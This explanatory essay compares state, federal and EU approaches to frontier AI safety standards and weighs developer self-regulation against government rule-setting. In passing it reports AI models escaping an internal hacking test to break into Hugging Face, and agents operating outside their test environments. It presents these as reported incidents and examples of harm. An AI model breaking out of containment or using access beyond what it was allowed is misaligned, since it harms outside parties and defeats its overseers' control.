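# Who should write the safety standards for frontier AI: governments or developers

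## What a safety standard decides, and who decides it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer for a user. Few companies can afford to train one. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in the field call these companies developers or labs.

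The skills that make frontier AI models useful also make them risky. A model that finds security flaws for an engineer to fix can also find them for an attacker. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2023, most large developers have also published a safety framework, a document that explains what they test for and how they will respond to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework lists a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. For each ability, the developer sets a threshold, the level at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt, and describes the safeguards.

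Companies began writing these documents voluntarily and could rewrite or drop them at any time. Lawmakers in three American states have since required the largest developers to publish a framework, but they let the developers decide most of what goes into it. Some people want developers to keep making those decisions, while others want to give the job to a government agency, an industry body under government supervision, or government-licensed private verifiers.

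A safety standard states what a developer must test, achieve or do to keep a model's risks acceptable. Setting one involves several decisions, and most laws and proposals assign those decisions to different people.

### The seven decisions

1. Whom the standard covers. Lawmakers usually draw the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because a company can work out that figure before anyone has tested what the model can do.
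2. How much risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster and a one-in-a-hundred chance call for very different precautions.
3. Which thresholds trigger action. A threshold turns a tolerance for risk into something that a tester can observe, for instance that a model can break into a defended company network without help.
4. How to test. The tester may give the model one attempt or a hundred, with or without hacking tools, and each of these choices moves the score.
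5. Which safeguards a developer must have. These include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.
6. Who judges compliance. It could be the developer's own staff, an outside auditor or a public official.
7. Who can penalise a developer or stop a release.

These decisions depend on one another. An agency that sets a threshold but leaves the testing to the developer gives up much of its control, because the developer can pick a test on which its model scores below the threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold will choose it more carefully if an official can block the release.

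Deciding how to test a model and deciding how much danger the public should accept call for different kinds of authority. Engineers who build a model know a great deal about how to test it, but that gives them no special standing to set the acceptable level of danger. That is a judgement about values, and the danger falls largely on people who never bought the product.

### The forms a rule can take

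Whoever writes a rule must also choose its form. A building code, for example, may prescribe a method, such as using plasterboard of a certain thickness. It may instead prescribe a result, such as a wall that withstands fire for an hour, and let the builder choose the material. Or the authorities may require the owner to study the building's fire hazards, write a fire plan and follow it.

All three forms are possible for frontier models. A method rule would name the tests that every developer must run and the filters it must install. A result rule might forbid the release of any model that an untrained user could use to take down a hospital's network despite the safeguards. A planning rule, which scholars call management-based regulation, would require each developer to set its own tests, thresholds and safeguards. The forms differ in what the rule-writer has to know in advance. The writer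 of a method rule must know which tests work, while the writer of a result rule needs a reliable way to measure the result. A planning rule requires the least advance knowledge because it leaves the most decisions to the developer.

Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires a firm to write its own rules and penalises it for breaking them. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who proposed the idea in the early 1980s, wanted a regulator to approve the rules before they took effect. The American states have adopted enforced self-regulation for frontier AI without requiring that approval.

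### California's SB 53

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before the signing, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

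*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

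A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capability, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before any release. The statute sets no minimum for any of these. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company picks them. It mentions national and international standards only by requiring the company to describe how it incorporates them.

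On acceptable risk, the legislature specified how large a harm has to be. Beyond the words "foreseeable and material", it did not specify how likely a harm may be before a developer has to act, so the company chooses that number or declines to use one. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control.

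The remaining duties mostly concern information. By the time it releases a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks for reporting dangers or violations.

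Only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making materially false statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. SB 53 does not require developers to get anyone's approval before a release.

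### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much closer to California's law as it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final amendments replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

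The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* remains distinctive in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report serious incidents to this office within 72 hours, and large developers pay its running costs. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence but is weaker, because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

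The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could plausibly make developers explain their thresholds at greater length. It probably could not set the thresholds itself, because the act, like California's, leaves those to the developer.

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor judge their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the Springfield Business Journal quoted him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a disclosure statement like New York's, and the requirement to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. From that date, or 90 days after a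 company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the company must also hire an auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Those states require developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

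The Illinois auditor gets unredacted documents and must have access to expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Still, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework and disclosure duties, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. An auditor can therefore find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the audit doesn't cover whether the test was any good or the threshold was sensible.

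Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, licensed verifiers would assess whether a developer's risk mitigation is adequate as well as whether the developer complies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years.

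### The European Union and the federal executive order

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials more to do. Its strictest tier for general-purpose models covers those "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong there once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act sets no capability thresholds and specifies no particular tests. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with developers taking part.

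The larger difference from the American states comes at the end of the chain. The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue the ceiling would be $600 million, against $1 million per violation in California. (The comparison isn't exact, as one failure could involve several violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit how many a state could pursue for a single day.)

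Congress has enacted nothing comparable, and the president has chosen voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, must develop benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Roll Call's *Executive Order Sets Voluntary Cyber Reviews for Advanced AI* (2026) explains that they must also design a voluntary scheme for developers to submit a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive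 Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Some of this testing predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing frontier models, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gives federal officials no power to keep a model off the market, even if its test results are worrying. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

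The table sets the five instruments side by side.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | US executive order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 June 2026; scheme due by 1 August 2026 |
| Whom it covers | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same tests as California | Same tests as California | Presumption above 10^25 operations; Commission can add models | Federal agencies set benchmarks; developers choose whether to take part |
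| Acceptable risk | Legislature defines the harms; developer decides how much chance is tolerable | As in California | As in California | Developer judges first; Commission can disagree | No rule |
| Thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, with guidance from the Code of Practice | Agencies, only for which models qualify |
| Tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; Commission can run its own | Developer and government, by agreement |
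| Safeguards | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; Commission can require more | No requirement on release |
| Judge of compliance | Developer, then attorney general | Developer, then state office and attorney general | Developer, annual auditor, then attorney general | Commission's AI Office | Nobody, as the scheme is voluntary |
| Penalties and power to stop a release | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no safety approval | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no safety approval | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; Commission can restrict or recall | None |

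### A model near its cyber threshold

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using well over 10^26 operations. In its framework, it promised to hold back any model that can complete half of a set of simulated network break-ins without human help until stronger safeguards are in place. The new model completes 46 percent. The company wants to release it in November 2026, when SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in effect.

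The legislature decided that the company and its model are covered, but the developer makes nearly every decision after that. It chose both the test and the 50 percent line, and SB 53 does not require it to leave a safety margin below that line. If the testers gave the model more attempts at each break-in, or better tools, the result might well rise from 46 percent to 53. The company must keep any commitment in its framework to test in a particular way, but if the framework is vague about this, SB 53 does not prescribe a method.

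The company could also change its threshold. Suppose a second round of tests comes out at 53 percent and management decides that 60 would have been the better threshold. SB 53 permits a developer to change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a plain reading, the company could change the threshold, release the model the following week and publish its reasons after that, unless the framework itself sets a slower procedure for amendments. The transparency report, however, has to appear by the day of release, with a summary of the risk assessments and their results. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity or public safety.

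Outsiders can evaluate a model before release if the developer invites them. The developer could give the model to CAISI, or to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does similar work for the British government. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under SB 53. The developer would then have to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it would not have to follow their advice.

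The attorney general gets involved only if there appears to be a violation, and a result of 46 percent is not one under a framework with a threshold of 50. The state could sue if the company broke its own testing rules or described the result in a materially misleading way, though the company could defend itself against a charge of misleading statements by showing that they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state would also have to learn of the violation, most likely from an employee on the company's own risk team. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.05 percent of this company's yearly revenue, and SB 53 does not give the attorney general power to block the release.

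Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The invented threshold fits that definition because it measures break-ins without human help. But many real worries about cyber capability concern criminals who use the model as a skilled assistant, and the statute covers expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not with hacking. A developer whose threshold measured help to human attackers could therefore argue that this part of its framework falls outside the statute, and that the state cannot penalise it for crossing that threshold.

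## The case for letting developers write the standards

Developers already make most of the decisions in a safety standard, and some people think they should keep doing so. The Trump administration leans toward this view, and Meta comes closest to it among the large developers. But the industry is divided. Anthropic and Google have each proposed a new oversight body outside the companies, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

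The first argument is that developers know more about their models than governments do. Their staff work with a new model for months before its public release. They see how it fails, notice when a test has become too easy for it, and can guess what it would do with better tools. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Trump telling reporters in September 2026, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Developers also invented many of the tests now in use, although universities and nonprofits built some of the important ones.

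Developers can also act faster than governments. A company can revise its framework in weeks, whereas Illinois's law will not require a framework until about a year and a half after its signing. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier.

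An outdated rule can also do harm by locking in a bad method. Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had required developers to give models multiple-choice biology exams to check whether the models could help someone make a weapon. Models now do well on such exams, and a high score is weak evidence of whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. Developers would still have to run the exam, and a pass might protect them in court long after the exam had lost credibility.

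That is a good argument against rules that prescribe methods, but a much weaker one against a government that sets the acceptable level of risk and leaves the testing to engineers. Some who hold this view mainly want developers to go first. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design ways of slowing AI development voluntarily before the US government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

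Finally, a developer has its own reasons to avoid harm, because it can lose customers and its victims can sue. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach. Duball notes that Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

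The legal threat may be weaker than it looks, because the main federal hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access, and a company can say it never intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

### How a safety framework works

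OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of what developers write when they are free to set their own standards. The April 2025 version covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

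OpenAI chose these thresholds with "severe harm" in mind, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are many times higher than the ones California uses to define catastrophic risk. A company that writes its own standard can plan for a far larger disaster than lawmakers did.

OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. If the scores are high or unclear, the company can order slower tests, such as attacks by expert testers or trials that measure how much the model helps people.

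A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. These might include monitoring for misuse, limiting the riskiest functions to vetted customers, and tightening security around the weights.

The sign-off happens inside the company. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A group of internal leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

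Revisions follow the same route, with a review at least once a year. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. But a competitor's carelessness can still lead OpenAI to lower its standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

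### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

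The document runs to one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. Each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
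2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord leaves almost everything else to the signatory. It sets no capability thresholds or acceptable level of risk, and it lists no required safeguards. As National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or whether anyone publishes the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Even the Illinois audit has stricter independence rules.

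In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what it intends. A developer that sets modest goals for its controls could therefore pass easily.

The four layers may not change much in practice, since the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that they don't appear to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

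The companies' less prominent promise to meet regularly "to establish standards and best practices" could matter more, because they might eventually write one standard together instead of six separate ones. Competitors who agree to slow down or hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord might in effect serve as one. That seems optimistic, since the accord changes no law and a private plaintiff has already sued four of the signatories on antitrust grounds.

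*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step". But it adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The signatories acknowledge in their text that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

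### What the Federal Trade Commission could enforce

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to National Law Review, a company faces no legal consequence for breaking a voluntary commitment. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and Zweifel-Keegan argues that it can therefore enforce commitments like these.

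Suppose a signatory tells customers that an independent evaluator checks its controls, but it has never hired one. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. Implied claims and half-truths count too, as National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains. A bank choosing an AI supplier could well care whether anyone had checked the model, so the case looks winnable.

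The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the accord and complains that it uses "should" throughout. But near the end the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which would be much more useful to an FTC lawyer than the statements about what companies should do.

The FTC's current priorities also favour this kind of case. It has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. By the end of September 2026 it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The investigation reportedly covers agents that operated outside their test environments. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants the FTC to use existing law before anyone writes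 new law.

Still, deception law only requires a company to do what it said it would. A developer that promised a weak test and ran it has deceived nobody. Developers can also usually withdraw an inconvenient promise openly before breaking it. For a first deception, the FTC generally obtains an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company disobeys that order.

The people at risk may also never have read the promise. Hugging Face, for example, would complain that OpenAI's models broke into its systems, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers. The ban on unfair practices might cover such injuries, but Ferguson has read it narrowly. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and under his leadership the agency cancelled the penalty order.

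### Meta's alternative to pre-release review

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sets out the company's position in his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*. He rejects the idea that the government should review models before release, and warns that the United States could lose its lead if release is delayed by even a month. Pielemeier and colleagues report that he would instead have developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

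Examining a model partway through training would let officials learn about it early without causing delays. But a half-trained model is an imperfect guide to the finished one, because developers add considerable capability late in training and more when they connect the model to tools. And if officials saw something alarming, they could only warn Meta, which would decide what to do.

Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Meta's proposals. Zuckerberg nevertheless signed an accord that includes an external audit. He called the accord "a significant positive step" and told reporters it was "a start". Signing it is compatible with leaving audits out of Meta's proposals, because an auditor that Meta hires can criticise its controls but can't delay a release.

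### The author's interest in a weak rule

Critics object that a company writing its own rules profits when those rules are weak. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed the accord, saying "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that a race between developers leads to unsafe decisions and that the public bears the consequences.

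This can happen without bad faith. Suppose a month's delay to add safeguards would cost a developer $50 million in sales, while releasing now adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million, so society is better off waiting. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, even if every victim sues and wins. Its expected loss from an accident is at most $20 million, so releasing now looks more profitable.

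Supporters reply that a developer's interests are closer to the public's than this suggests. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting. A company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals needs a reputation for safety, and one bad accident could ruin it. The accord's outside auditors and board committees also give people outside the product team a chance to object. Supporters can add that large developers may profit from official rules as well. Ferguson has described the labs' campaign for safety regulation as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central.

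The reply is convincing for frequent, visible failures that hurt paying customers, but much less so for rare disasters that harm strangers, which frontier safety standards are mostly meant to prevent. Developers may also fail to act on dangers they learn about first. Duball notes a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach.

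### The 46 percent model again

The hypothetical developer from the previous section promised to hold back any model that could complete half of a set of simulated network break-ins, and its new model completed 46 percent. Suppose its testers read through the failures and find that in a third of them the model had found a way in but run out of time. With a longer time limit, it might have scored 64 percent. An official who saw only the original score would miss this. The testers could also fix the test within a couple of weeks, faster than any legislature could.

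They also know that fixing it would delay the release. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the internal safety group could treat the model as over the threshold regardless of its first score, but the chief executive would make the final decision. If the company had signed the accord, an outside auditor might notice the short time limit, but only if the company had asked it to examine the test itself as well as whether staff ran it. The board committee would then receive a report but have no rule about what to do next.

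The FTC could act if the company advertised the 46 percent figure as proof that the model was safe but didn't disclose the time limit. If the company disclosed the limit and the likely effect of extending it, the FTC would have little basis for acting, and the company could still release the model.

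## The case for standards written by government

Consumer groups, AI safety organisations and lawmakers from both parties want the government to write at least part of the safety standard for frontier AI. Some bills before Congress would let a public official delay the release of a frontier model, and Anthropic has proposed an agency with some power over releases.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early version of the case. The paper had 24 authors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author didn't mean endorsing every claim. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and that models can spread quickly. It concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection,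 and that government would have to help create the standards, find out what developers were building, and make them comply, perhaps by licensing the release or even the development of models. But it also said that companies, academics and public groups should take part in writing the standards.

Some developers agreed at the time. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Microsoft proposed licences for models and for the data centres that train them, as Pielemeier and colleagues note. OpenAI now wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body, but its proposal doesn't address whether CAISI could halt a release.

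A government can also write standards without issuing licences. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called a licensing agency impractical and anti-competitive. He still wanted a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce technical and behavioural standards. His 2026 essay, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, discusses how to get labs to make decisions in the public interest.

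### Most of the harm falls on other people

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A simple economic model shows why a company that ignores this cost chooses too little safety.

Let *s* be a developer's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no remaining risk). Precautions cost 100*s*² million dollars, so each further step costs more than the last. The expected harm from the developer's models is 100(1 − *s*) million dollars. Society pays for both, so its total cost is

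100*s*² + 100(1 − *s*).

This total is lowest at *s* = 0.5, where its slope, 200*s* − 100, equals zero. If the developer bears only 20 percent of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, it instead minimises 100*s*² + 20(1 − *s*) and chooses *s* = 0.1.

| Safety level | Precautions ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Total ($m) | Developer's own cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the developer's choice | 1 | 90 | 91 | 19 |
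| 0.5, the best for society | 25 | 50 | 75 | 35 |
| 0.9, an over-strict rule | 81 | 10 | 91 | 83 |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 would cost the developer $16 million and save everyone else $32 million. A developer that cares mainly about profit won't make that trade unless someone requires it to. But a government could also demand too much, since the last row shows that requiring 0.9 is exactly as wasteful as having no rule. Any requirement between 0.1 and 0.9 would be an improvement, but officials have to know enough to choose one in that range.

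### What liability law can and can't correct

In this model, nobody has to write a safety standard if courts make the developer pay for all the harm it causes. The developer's costs would then match society's, so it would choose 0.5 on its own.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wants prosecutors and courts to start with the laws they have. She points out that product liability covers dangerous goods, negligence law covers careless companies, and executives can be personally liable for unlawful acts. Several judges have already let lawsuits against AI companies go past the initial stage.

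Even imperfect liability helps a lot. If victims recover compensation for half of the harm that now falls on them, the developer's share of the harm rises from 20 to 60 percent, and it chooses 0.3. The total cost then falls from $91 million to $79 million, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. Officials also have less room for error, because only a requirement between 0.3 and 0.7 would now do better than leaving the developer alone.

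Liability works worst for catastrophes. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and, as the previous section showed, a company can't pay more than it is worth. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* notes that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population. The article concludes that government must act beforehand, through licensing, independent tests and the legal authority to halt an activity.

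That is a good argument for setting rules about catastrophes in advance, and it leaves ordinary harms to the courts. Khan also wants Congress to go beyond liability, and suggests mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

### Competition punishes the careful developer

A developer may want to be careful but be unable to afford it. Suppose two developers could each spend two more months on testing. Each developer's delay makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $200 million to each company. But a developer that waits alone loses $1 billion in sales to its rival.

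If two rival developers both wait to release, each is $400 million better off than if neither waits. If only one waits, it ends up $800 million worse off, and its rival gains $1.2 billion. Each developer therefore makes more money by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and miss the $400 million. A binding rule that required both to wait would make both of them richer.

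Senator Adam Schiff of California argues against voluntary commitments because he sees "too much of a collective action problem" and fears that companies that put safety first will fall behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin similarly warn of a "race to the bottom" without uniform, enforceable standards.

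Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because a rival could get ahead, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, but that he had become convinced the risks required more caution.

The argument shows that developers need a rule that binds all of them, but not that officials have to write it. An industry body could write the same rule if someone enforced it. The argument also has a gap, because Schiff calls the problem global and an American rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from releasing early.

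### Who may accept a risk for everyone

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He may be right, since people accept road deaths in return for cars. But *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) asks whether people like Altman should make that decision.

Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, argues that companies which profit from a product should not be the only ones "deciding how much risk our societies should accept". This objection would hold even if developers chose well. If the developer in the model picked 0.5 out of conscience, other people would still bear 80 percent of the remaining harm without having been asked.

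House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI, as Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'* reports. Representative Ted Lieu responded that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or airplanes.

Lieu has the better of this exchange. Johnson's point concerns knowledge, and a legislature can hire or consult people who have it.

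But the argument for leaving this decision to public institutions depends on how well those institutions work. Khan herself says money in politics has distorted Congress, and even popular, bipartisan proposals often fail to get a vote. The argument also covers fewer decisions than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it applies much more to the acceptable level of risk than to technical choices about testing.

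### The coalition letter to the Senate

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the secretary could also send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were considering whether officials should have to involve federal courts to block a model, and whether to stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". If Congress left the word undefined, developers would have the first chance to decide what it meant.

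On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners made three demands:

1. The government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluations and audits should be mandatory, and should examine models before developers use them internally as well as before public release.
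3. Congress should set a floor for regulation and let states add stricter rules.

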